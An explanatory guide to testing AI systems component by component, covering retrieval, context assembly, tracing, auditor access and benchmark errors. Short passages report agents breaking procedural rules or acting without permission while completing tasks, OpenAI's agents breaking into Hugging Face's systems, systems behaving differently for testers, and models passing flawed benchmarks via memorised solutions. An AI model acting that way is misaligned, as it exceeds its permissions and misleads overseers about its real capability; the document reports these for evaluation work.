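# Evaluating AI systems beyond their user interface: finding failures in the model, data, context and orchestration

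## The parts of a deployed AI system and why its answers do not show which part failed

Evaluating an AI system means giving it tasks and judging the results. Most people do this from the outside, by typing a question, reading the answer and marking it right or wrong. This can show that something is broken, but seldom what to repair, because the product is rarely a language model on its own. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text, and companies combine it with stored documents, search, standing instructions, links to other software, and filters.

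*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes the model as the engine and the system as the complete product around it. It warns that a model with a strong leaderboard score may still fail once a company adds its own data, safeguards and workflows. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's report on a pilot that paired companies' real applications with outside testing firms, explains that every data source, process or system connected to the model is another possible point of failure.

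### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks their company's AI assistant how long unused leave carries over. The question goes through several stages before an answer appears.

An input filter first checks the employee's message and blocks or masks problematic content, such as a pasted identity number. A router, which may be a few fixed rules or a smaller model, then chooses the next step. A greeting can go straight to the main model, a question about company rules should trigger a search of the company's documents, and a question about the employee's own balance needs the payroll software.

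For this question, the router should choose the search. This step, called retrieval, searches a document store for passages to give the model. It usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A question and a passage on the same subject have embeddings that lie close together. An earlier job split every policy into passages, or chunks, computed an embedding for each and stored them all in an index. The system now computes an embedding for the question and fetches the few chunks with the nearest embeddings. Retrieving passages and giving them to the model to use in its answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

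Next, the system assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one call: the standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the earlier conversation, the retrieved passages, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's message. Models accept a limited amount of text, so the assembly code selects, orders and shortens this material. The model then writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a payroll lookup. If it requests a tool, the surrounding code runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A system in which the model chooses a series of such actions is an agent. Finally, an output filter checks the draft answer for content the employee should not receive.

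The employee sees one sentence, and any of these stages could have spoiled it.

### Four places where a fault can sit

It helps to sort the stages into four places:

- The model, together with its serving: the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its output, including the settings that govern how it picks each next word.
- The data: the stored documents, the index over them and the search that fetches passages.
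- The context: what the assembly code put in front of the model, in what order, and what it left out.
- The orchestration: the code that decides which model, tool, filter or agent runs next and passes results between them.

These divisions are conventions, and other people divide systems differently. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists five typical components: input filter, output filter, system prompt, external knowledge base and model. In the scheme above, the two filters belong to orchestration, the system prompt to context, and the knowledge base to data. IMDA's list has no separate entry for routing or for the code that shortens passages.

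The *AI Testing Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a security community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, also has four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. The names are familiar, but the layers cover different things. The guide puts its test for manipulated embeddings under application, although embeddings are stored in the document index. It puts the test for poisoned training sets under model, but the one for poisoned fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) under infrastructure. A related project, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, divides agent systems into reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents.

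None of these lists is wrong, but a finding such as "a fault in the data layer" means little until the tester says which list it refers to. Some faults also fall on the border between two layers. A policy cut in half is a data fault if the indexing job cut it and a context fault if the context-assembly code did, but the model receives the same half in both cases.

### One wrong sentence with four causes

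Last year the company let staff carry unused leave over for 12 months. In January it cut the period to 3 months, and the new policy opens with the previous rule before stating the new one. The assistant answers the employee's question with "Unused leave carries over for 12 months."

At least four faults produce exactly that sentence. Evaluators can tell them apart using the trace, the ordered record of every model call, retrieval, tool call and decision in one run.

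| What happened | What the trace shows | Place | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned last year's policy | An outdated document among the retrieved passages | Data | Withdraw the old policy and rebuild the index |
| The search found the current policy, but the assembly code cut it off after the opening | The 3-month rule is in the retrieved passage and missing from the context | Context | Change the length limit or the way the code shortens text |
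| The model received the whole current policy and took the old figure for the new one | The 3-month rule is in the context and the answer contradicts it | Model | Change the instructions or the model |
| The router skipped the search, and the model fell back on a rule common in its training text | No retrieval step at all | Orchestration | Correct the routing rule |

A tester who sees only the answer may well blame hallucination and ask for a better model. But in three of the four cases, the model's response was reasonable given the information it had. A better model might have responded that the current policy was missing, but in the outdated-policy case, nothing in its input would have indicated a problem.

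Published lists of errors already name some of these causes. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes classes for misinterpretation, where the model misrepresents retrieved content, and "parametric overreliance", where it uses knowledge from training instead of the documents. The misread policy fits misinterpretation. The skipped search is harder to classify, because anyone who inspected only the model call would see overreliance, even though the model had no documents to use.

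Labelling a failure as retrieval or generation matters because different people fix each kind with different tools, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It gives the example of an assistant that wrongly tells an insurance officer that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). To classify such failures, it proposes a rule based on two scores computed from the trace. Context recall measures how much of the needed information the retrieved passages contain, and faithfulness measures how far those passages support the answer. Low recall means a retrieval failure, while adequate recall with low faithfulness means a generation failure. If both scores are adequate, the reference answer or the grader is probably wrong, and a person should check.

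On 600 simulated wrong answers with a planted cause, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undecided, and agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. That is encouraging, but the rule can assign only those two causes. In the leave question, a skipped search gets a recall of zero, so the people who maintain the documents receive a complaint even though the documents are in order. If the passage was cut off after retrieval and the tester computes recall on what the search returned, recall looks perfect and the failure is attributed to the model, which never received the leave rule. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) avoids this by tracking preprocessing, retrieval, "packing" (its word for context assembly) and generation as separate sources of failure.

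No single part is a safe default guess for where a failure began. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents from working systems by the part where each began: 25.3% in retrieval, 20.7% in generation, 19.3% in tools and 18.7% in orchestration. Someone who always blamed retrieval, the most common origin, would be wrong about three times in four. The categories also overlap, since many of the generation failures followed from worse retrieval. A model that receives incoherent passages tends to produce a plausible answer they don't support.

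### Right answers reached the wrong way

A failed search is harder to notice when the answer is correct, because people rarely investigate correct answers. Say the assistant correctly replies "3 months", but the trace shows that the search returned only the travel policy and a page on notice periods. The model either guessed or took "3 months" from the page on notice periods. The answer passes the test, and the assistant will keep saying "3 months" after the company changes the rule to 6 months. IMDA cites correct answers given despite irrelevant documents as a reason to test the parts even when the outputs look satisfactory.

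Finding the right words in the retrieved passages does not show that retrieval worked, because a short answer such as "3 months" can appear in many unrelated passages. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives "South" and "5,000" as examples of this problem. Its test counts a retrieval as successful only if the passage comes from the correct source.

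*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tested several question-answering systems on 59 questions about American preventive-care guidelines. The best system answered 71% correctly, but the passages it retrieved contained the answer for only 57.6% of the questions. That is about 42 correct answers and 34 questions with evidence, so at least 8 of the correct answers had no support in the passages. The same model got 35% right with no documents, which suggests that the unsupported answers came from what it had learned in training.

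The paper's more striking figure, 33.9% "lucky guesses", should be read cautiously because it doesn't take correctness into account. Sivakumar and colleagues applied that label when the passages lacked the answer but a second model, acting as judge, still rated the response as faithful to them. Another 49.2% of responses counted as "effective use". The two classes together make up 83.1% of responses, but only 71% of responses were correct, so some of those in the two classes must have been wrong. The lower bound of 8 in 42 is safer, but it comes from one small test of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

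An agent's steps matter even when its final result is correct, because they have effects in the world. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it ends in the correct state but breaks the procedure. It counted about 27% of the successes of OpenAI's GPT-5 as corrupt, along with 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, reports similar results for newer models. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission it needed, in 126 it took an action or sent a message without evidence, and in 88 it did something the rules prohibited (one run can count in more than one group). The share of completed runs in which the agent broke a rule rose from 11%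 on the lightest cases to 45% on the hardest. A hospital that chose its agent by completed cases alone would not see how often each agent broke the rules. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of the ones it completed, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Singapore AISI notes, however, that an agent with an open-ended task may reach the right goal by an unexpected route, in which case a test that requires one exact sequence of tool calls would mark good work as bad. The wrong routes in *BABA-Bench* are wrong because they broke a stated rule.

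### Output testing and component testing

IMDA calls the two approaches output testing and component testing. Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks whether its overall behaviour meets expectations. Component testing examines the application's internals to check that it produces correct outputs "through the intended pathways". To test a component, a tester can either run it alone, as programmers do in a unit test, or run the whole system with and without it and compare the results, which researchers call an ablation.

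For the staff assistant, a test in isolation might send 50 policy questions to the search alone, without the model, and count how often it returns the current policy. A test with and without the part would run the same 50 questions through the whole assistant, once normally and once with the search switched off. If the two scores are nearly the same, either the model could already answer the questions without the passages or it isn't using them. Both tests are needed because a search can do well in isolation and still contribute nothing to the answers.

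Output testing is still a serious method. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, deliberately chose black-box testing for two public-facing chatbots they tested for Singapore's government technology agency. They chose it because it mirrors what a real user does and because the same tests then work on any application, however its developers built it. They prepared 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder variants, and the tests exposed risks before release, while the developers could still address them.

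Parts that pass tests alone can fail together. *Compound AI System Reliability* describes a company whose scheduled re-indexing job silently switched to a different embedding model, while the software that embeds users' questions stayed on the old one. Neither embedding model seems to have been defective, but their embeddings were incompatible, and the average similarity between questions and retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of passages, but they were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Testing each embedding model separately would probably have found nothing. Sending a few questions with known answers through the whole system every morning might well have revealed the problem on the first day, though not its cause.

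Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) measured this systematically in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. They built RAG systems from interchangeable parts and compared the improvement from each part alone with the improvement from the parts together. Based on separate measurements, three changes to retrieval should together have improved the system's ranking of relevant documents by 47%. Combined, they improved it by 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%. Levy and colleagues suspect that the techniques partly do the same job, so the second one added has less left to improve.

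Their results for faithfulness were different. The separate gains predicted an improvement of 28% and the best full system delivered 32%, so the gains added up about as expected. But a tester cannot use one measure as a proxy for the other, because retrieval quality and faithfulness had essentially no correlation across matched configurations (r = −0.01). Faithfulness was also highest with the quality gates off, even though these checks are meant to catch weak answers and send them back for improvement. On one question that needed evidence from several documents, a gate triggered a round of refinement that discarded 14 of the 15 retrieved passages.

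So the system needs to be tested as a whole, under realistic conditions. In the same study, the configuration that ranked documents best in collections of 5,000 and 15,000 fell behind another in collections of 25,000 or more. Output tests check the whole system, but a single total score can hide the collapse of one part, and a drop in the score doesn't show which part to repair. Singapore AISI gives the example of a data leak. Depending on whether the leak happens during a tool call or in the final answer, the developers may need to fix the safeguards on tools, the output filter, the system prompt or all of them. To find out which, they need a record of what each part received and passed on, which ordinary users never see.

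## Mapping the system, getting access and recording its runs

A tester has to know what a system's parts are before finding out what each one received and passed on. But when one team owns the documents, another owns the search and an outside provider runs the model, there may be nobody who can list all the parts.

### Drawing the map

The simplest map is a table with one row for each part. It lists what the part takes in, what it passes on, which version is running and who can change it. For the staff assistant, it might look like this:

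| Part | Takes in | Passes on | Version to note | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Employee's message | Message, perhaps with details masked | Rule set | Security team |
| Router | Filtered message | Choice of search, payroll tool or model | Routing rules | Developers |
| Index | Policy documents | Chunks and their embeddings | Build date, embedding model | HR (documents), data team (indexing job) |
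| Search | Question | Chunks with scores | Embedding model, number of chunks | Data team |
| Context assembly | System prompt, history, chunks, message | Context | Code release, prompt version, length limit | Developers |
| Model | Context | Draft answer or tool request | Exact model name, sampling settings | Outside provider, developers (settings) |
| Payroll tool | Employee number | Leave balance | Software release | Payroll vendor |
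| Output filter | Draft answer | Final answer | Rule set | Security team |

The last column matters because someone else's change can introduce a fault. In the re-indexing incident, a map that listed the embedding model in both the index row and the search row would have shown that the two had to change together.

An outside provider can also update a model without changing its name. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a paper on investigating AI incidents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn that such updates make failures hard to reproduce. They list proving which model version produced a response as an unsolved problem.

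A map can be informative on its own. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call this kind of description a system's "skeleton". When the social network X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of the posts a user saw came from accounts the user didn't follow. But two systems with the same skeleton can behave very differently, so the map only shows the tester where to look. Design documents also go out of date, so it helps to send one question through the system and compare its trace with the map.

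### Checkpoints, and the Changi summariser

A checkpoint is a place between two parts where someone can state the correct value in advance. For example, when an employee asks the staff assistant about carrying over leave, the router should choose the search, the results should include the current leave policy, and the context should contain the 3-month rule. If the employee asks about their own balance, the payroll request should carry their own employee number. A half-finished draft makes a poor checkpoint because many different drafts would be fine. For agents that choose their own steps, Singapore AISI suggests checking the resulting state, such as whether the agent updated a file correctly, regardless of which tool it used.

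The best-documented example comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, a Singapore pilot with outside testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes an application at Changi General Hospital that reads free-text colonoscopy and tissue reports. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths in the bowel), and recommends follow-up based on American guidelines. The application does both with a single prompt to a fine-tuned Claude model.

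Before the pilot, the hospital scored the finished summaries with an off-the-shelf metric for summary quality. Such a metric may give every claim equal weight, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless. The testing firm, SoftServe, split the evaluation in two. The hospital changed its prompt so that the model also listed the eight facts in a fixed format, and clinical experts helped prepare reference facts and recommendations for about 100 past reports. SoftServe then wrote the guideline's decision tree as a Python program, which always gives the same recommendation for the same facts. With these pieces, a tester can make four comparisons:

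| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The model's facts with the experts' facts | Reading the report. The guideline plays no part |
| The model's facts with one another (for instance, no adenomas found, but a size given for the largest one) | Contradictions in the extraction, with no need for a reference answer |
| The model's recommendation with the tree's recommendation for the model's own facts | Applying the guideline. A misread report cannot cause a mismatch here |
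| The tree's recommendation for the model's facts with the experts' recommendation | Whether the misreadings would change the patient's care |

The scores are confidential, but AI Verify Foundation reports some of the testers' observations. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though the fact check had failed. Several criteria can lead to the same recommendation, so a patient with one large polyp might get the same follow-up date even if the model miscounts the small ones. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, and the same misreading could change the advice for another patient. Extracting the facts one at a time also seemed to be significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This suggests a possible fix that a single score for the whole summary could not have revealed.

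The checks also had faults. The Python program didn't cover some edge cases, and a missing rule looks like a model error in any comparison that uses the tree. Running the experts' facts through the tree could have exposed such gaps, because the result should match the experts' recommendation. SoftServe planned a consistency check of the reference answers but didn't carry it out during the pilot.

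The hospital changed the prompt to create the checkpoint, so SoftServe tested a slightly different application from the one the clinicians had been using. Asking a model to list its facts may change how thoroughly it processes the report. A tester who adds a checkpoint this way should run the original prompt on the same reports and see whether the recommendations differ.

### What a trace must hold

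Checkpoints work well for test cases with prepared answers. When a real user reports a failure, the tester depends on the trace, and a trace that omits one item can leave two explanations standing. For later diagnosis it should hold:

- **The exact context sent to the model.** The prompt template and the list of passages are not enough, because the assembly code may have cut something in between.
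- **Model and prompt versions.** This includes both the model the system requested and the model that answered, since a gateway in between can send the request elsewhere.
- **Sampling settings.** These control how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The limit on output length belongs here too, because a low limit can cut off an answer.
- **Random seeds,** where the provider offers them. A seed is the starting number for the random choices.
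- **Identifiers and scores of the retrieved passages,** including any that the assembly code later dropped.
- **Tool inputs and outputs,** with error messages.
- **Routing decisions,** including the rule or score behind each one.
- **External state:** the date, the version of the index, the user's permissions, any stored memory, and the contents of whatever records the tools read.

Developers tend to forget external state because it lies outside their own code. HR may edit the leave policy without changing its identifier, so the trace needs a version number or a copy of the document. External state also makes replay difficult, because a run restarted from the middle needs that state to be as it was the first time.

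Some of this evidence disappears within moments. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears and advise investigators to collect the shortest-lived first. This includes the assembled context and the model's working memory on the chip, because systems rarely save either. Document stores and configuration last longer but keep changing, so they recommend taking snapshots of the stores and freezing the configuration versions.

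### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If every product records its runs differently, an outside tester has to learn a new format each time. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring, is trying to prevent this with its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which sets out common names for what a trace should hold. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call, a retrieval or a tool call. The conventions have fields for most of the list above: the requested and the responding model, sampling settings, seed, messages, passage identifiers with scores, and tool arguments with results. They describe reusing a seed only as making the same result "more likely".

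The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to the software company Greptime (2026), every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, and the record for retrievals was added only in version 1.40. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development" there, and had no official release by 21 August. A team that adopts the conventions now should therefore note which version it uses, or its old traces may become hard to compare with new ones.

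Default settings cause a bigger problem for diagnosis. OpenTelemetry says recording tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer turns this on, because this text is often sensitive and expensive to store. Recording retrieved passages, tool arguments and tool results is also optional.

For the wrong answer about leave, a default trace would show whether a search took place, which would expose a skipped search. It would not show which passages came back or what reached the model, so the other three causes (an outdated, cut-off or misread policy) would look much the same, apart from a hint in the token counts.

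With OpenTelemetry, developers can write the text into the trace itself, which suits testing before release, or store it separately and put only a reference in the trace, which suits live systems. Separate storage allows stricter access to the text than to the rest of the trace. Before the move, the conventions had no standard field for a prompt version or an index version in the records for model calls and retrievals, so a team would have to add its own.

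### Levels of access

What a tester can conclude depends on what the system's owner lets them see. For the leave answer, the levels compare as follows:

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Type questions and read answers | The answer is wrong |
| The system's API, a channel through which programs send requests | Send thousands of questions with controlled wording | How often the answer is wrong, and which wordings trigger the error |
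| Traces | Read what each part received and passed on | Where the 3-month rule went missing |
| Code and configuration | Change or remove one part and run the system again | Whether that part caused the error |
| Model weights, the learned numbers inside the model | Study the model's internal activity, or train it further | Perhaps why the model misread a policy that it did receive |

The evaluation has to use an API that runs the whole product. A provider's API for the bare model bypasses the company's documents and filters, so its results are weak evidence of how the assistant behaves.

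A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. Someone with the weights but no access to the document store could study the model for months without finding last year's leave policy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an invented example in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its prompts, traces and document store for tampering, but only the model's provider can check for poisoned training data. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause, with much less confidence.

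The usual labels for these levels are black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but "grey-box" has two meanings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to logs, prompts, document stores, traces and orchestration settings, but not the model's weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use it to mean partial access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They put source code, documentation, training data and deployment details in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A contract that promises a tester "grey-box access" should therefore list what the tester will be able to access.

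A company that builds on a rented model normally has its own traces and code but not the model's weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the most common position in practice. It gives the company enough access to locate many faults. In the leave error, three of the four causes lie in parts the company controls, and it could at least tell from the trace that the fourth lies in the model.

Outside testers usually get less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that their access to the most advanced systems is often limited to a black-box API and depends on the developer's discretion. Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*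 (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing, in which the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, is not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the tester has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. Developers who know the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases and leave the flaw in place. When a test finds a problem, the output gives little guidance on how to fix it, beyond training on the examples that failed.

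The paper points out that black-box access hides which subsystems exist, so a tester can't study an input or output filter separately from the model. If an assistant refuses to give instructions for making a weapon, the model may have declined or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters when someone reuses the model without the filter. This argument is the paper's most relevant to locating faults, but it takes up only a few lines. Most of the other evidence concerns the model itself, such as attacks that use its internal calculations, and supports access to weights more than access to traces.

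Cen and Alur give more weight to the strengths of black-box testing. In their view, it is the minimum every auditor needs because it produces evidence about the system people will use. Training data and design documents can't provide that evidence, since the same data and design can produce many different models. Black-box tests also reveal fewer trade secrets, and the same test works on many systems and still works after a developer rebuilds one. Cen and Alur accept that such tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They recommend first deciding what the audit has to prove, then asking for any additional access needed to prove it.

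That seems right, but they are too confident when they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, because a system can respond differently to a tester than to an ordinary user. One of the three experiments by Goyal and colleagues deals with this problem.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model's internals they could see. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to one hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's calculation) was crucial in detecting lies by four large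 language models, and deeper access added little. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on.

The amount of access an auditor needs depends on the question, and more data can sometimes make up for less access. But the experiments on group differences and on manipulation used small classifiers, and "access" always meant access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues mention logs and documentation only as resources that others could add to the comparison.

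A similar trade-off probably exists for pipelines. A patient tester with only an API could ask about rules at the beginning and end of 30 long policies. If the assistant answered correctly about the beginnings but not the endings, something would probably be cutting the documents short. The tester still couldn't tell whether it was the indexing job or the assembly code, but a single trace would show which.

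### What got in the way during the pilot

Testers in the Global AI Assurance Pilot did not always get this access. Among the pilot's 17 deployments, AI Verify Foundation counted 4 in which a lack of detailed tracing inside the application hindered testers, and 5 in which confidentiality, privacy or security constraints affected access to test data, system prompts and sometimes the application itself. Another 5 had trouble with the API or its speed. The most common problem was finding or generating suitable test data, which affected 13 deployments.

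The figure of 4 probably understates the lack of tracing, because testers who check only outputs won't notice that traces are missing. These companies had also volunteered for testing, so uninvited testers can expect more resistance. The pilot is now a permanent programme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), which publishes a case study or report from each test.

Companies have reasons to limit access. A full trace of the staff assistant contains employees' questions about sick leave and pay, and a system prompt may reveal how a product works. Privacy protection can also hamper a company's own engineers. In 2025, limits on reading user conversations slowed Anthropic's search for faults in how it served its models. But restricting outsiders to an API doesn't remove the risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used APIs to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

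Developers can share access without handing everything over. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run analyses on a model without copying it, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. For an ordinary business application, a simpler arrangement may be enough. In at least two of the pilot's deployments, the company gave the testers access to a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. If the employees and questions in that copy are invented, the team can record every word without exposing anyone's private data, though the system prompt may still need protection.

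### Deciding how deep to test

Output testing alone is enough when nobody needs to know why the system fails. A buyer choosing between two finished products only needs to know which one gives better answers, because the seller is responsible for repairs. A regulator comparing 20 systems needs a test that works on all of them. For a low-stakes chatbot that meets its target on realistic questions, testing inside the application may not be worth the extra work. AI Verify Foundation considers such testing more suitable for high-stakes uses because of the effort it takes.

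That effort can be modest. The hospital and SoftServe spent about 30 hours on the Changi tests, while many of the pilot's participants needed 50 to 100. But Changi was an easy case. It had one model and no retrieval, and unlike in most applications, a programmer could turn its guideline into a decision tree that gave the right answers.

Finding rare, serious failures by testing outputs takes many prompts. If each prompt independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence therefore takes about 92,000 prompts for each type of failure. A guest article in the foundation's report gives a figure of about 10,000, which IMDA repeats, but that many prompts would give only a 63% chance of catching the failure. If the failure arises in a filter or a routing rule, testing that part directly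 with inputs chosen to trigger the failure can take far fewer runs.

Testing the parts is also worthwhile when the outputs fall short and someone has to fix them, when an agent can do damage before reaching a correct result, or when a faulty method that gives the right answer now would soon give a wrong one. The team can leave these tests until it needs them, but it needs to record runs from the start. A reasonable compromise for a live system is to keep versions, identifiers, scores and routing decisions for every request, and to keep the full text for a shorter time under stricter access.

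### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26(6) require both the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The high-risk category includes software that ranks job applicants, but probably not an assistant that only answers questions about leave policy.

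These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. For systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the change is in a new Article 113, which postpones the sections of the Act that contain the logging rules.

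Ben, who writes for the blog of the software vendor Grepture, warns companies against waiting to record what their systems send to the model. They can easily set a six-month retention period in December 2027, but they won't be able to recover unrecorded inputs from 2026. Grepture has an interest in giving this advice, but the advice is also sound for debugging.

Logs that comply with Article 12 may still lack the information needed to diagnose a fault. For most systems, the Act specifies the purpose of the logs but not their exact fields. A log with the time, the user, the model's name and the final decision might help a company notice that its hiring software had started rejecting more applicants. The company would also need a record of the context the model received to find out whether the model misread the CVs or was given only their first pages.

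## Checking that a failure is real before looking for its cause

A test can fail although the system worked. The expected answer may be out of date, the grader may reject a good answer, or the machine running the test may run out of memory. A tester who goes straight to the trace will probably find something odd in it anyway, and may end up repairing a part that was fine. It is cheaper to rule out these causes first, in this order:

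1. Reproduce the failure from the recorded input.
2. Repeat the run to see how often it fails.
3. Grade the result again by hand.
4. Inspect the test harness, the software that sets up the cases, runs the system and scores the results.
5. Only then look for a fault in the system.

A sample of passed tests should go through the same checks, because most of these errors can also turn a failure into a pass.

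### Reproducing the failure and repeating the run

Suppose an employee complains in January that the staff assistant said unused leave carries over for 12 months. The tester asks the same question and gets "3 months". The fault may be intermittent, or HR may have replaced the policy in the index since the employee asked. The employee may also have asked in December, when 12 months was the right answer. To find out which happened, the tester restores the date, index version, user's permissions, model version and sampling settings recorded in the trace, then runs the question again. If the provider has since changed the model, an exact rerun is impossible, and the tester should file the complaint as "not reproduced" instead of "fixed".

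A single passing rerun is weak evidence that a failure wasn't real. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, three reruns will all pass 51% of the time, and it takes 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again. The same variation can look like a regression. If the assistant answers each of 100 questions correctly 80% of the time, about 16 will go from pass to fail between two runs of an unchanged system, and about 16 will go from fail to pass.

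An agent's total score varies between runs too. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove chance from word choice. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20. A tester should therefore run the unchanged system at least twice before comparing it with anything else.

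Whether an occasional error counts as a failure depends on the product. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the probability that all of them do. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, three attempts give a pass@k of 98% and a pass^k of 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about pass@k, but employees who ask about their leave once and act on the answer need the consistency that pass^k measures.

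According to Anthropic, when a leading model scores 0% on a task over many attempts, the task is most often broken.

### Wrong answer keys and unfair tests

A person regrading a result should read the task, the source material and the system's answer before seeing the grader's verdict, which might sway them. For the leave question, they might find that the answer key dates from last year and still lists 12 months. An assistant that correctly replies "3 months" would then fail the test, while one whose search fetches the old policy would pass.

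Graders can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After the fixes, the score rose to 95%, though part of that gain may have come from the agent's software, which Anthropic also made less restrictive. The evaluation organisation METR found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

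Careful screening does not remove all such errors. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in an open-source project, and an agent solves it if its code change passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

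In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for details that correct solutions didn't need. One bug report was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered functions that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

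The 59.4% is a share of the problems OpenAI selected because models often failed them, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Any team that has to check a large test set can use the same selection method, since cases that fail repeatedly are a good place to look for bad tests.

Flawed tests can also expose false successes, because a function name that the problem doesn't mention is hard to guess without having seen the original solution. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model of that name, which Anthropic released in June, scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. If Vals AI ran all 500 problems, the model failed 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses or sensible inferences from the surrounding code, but others probably come from solutions in the training data. OpenAI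 found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

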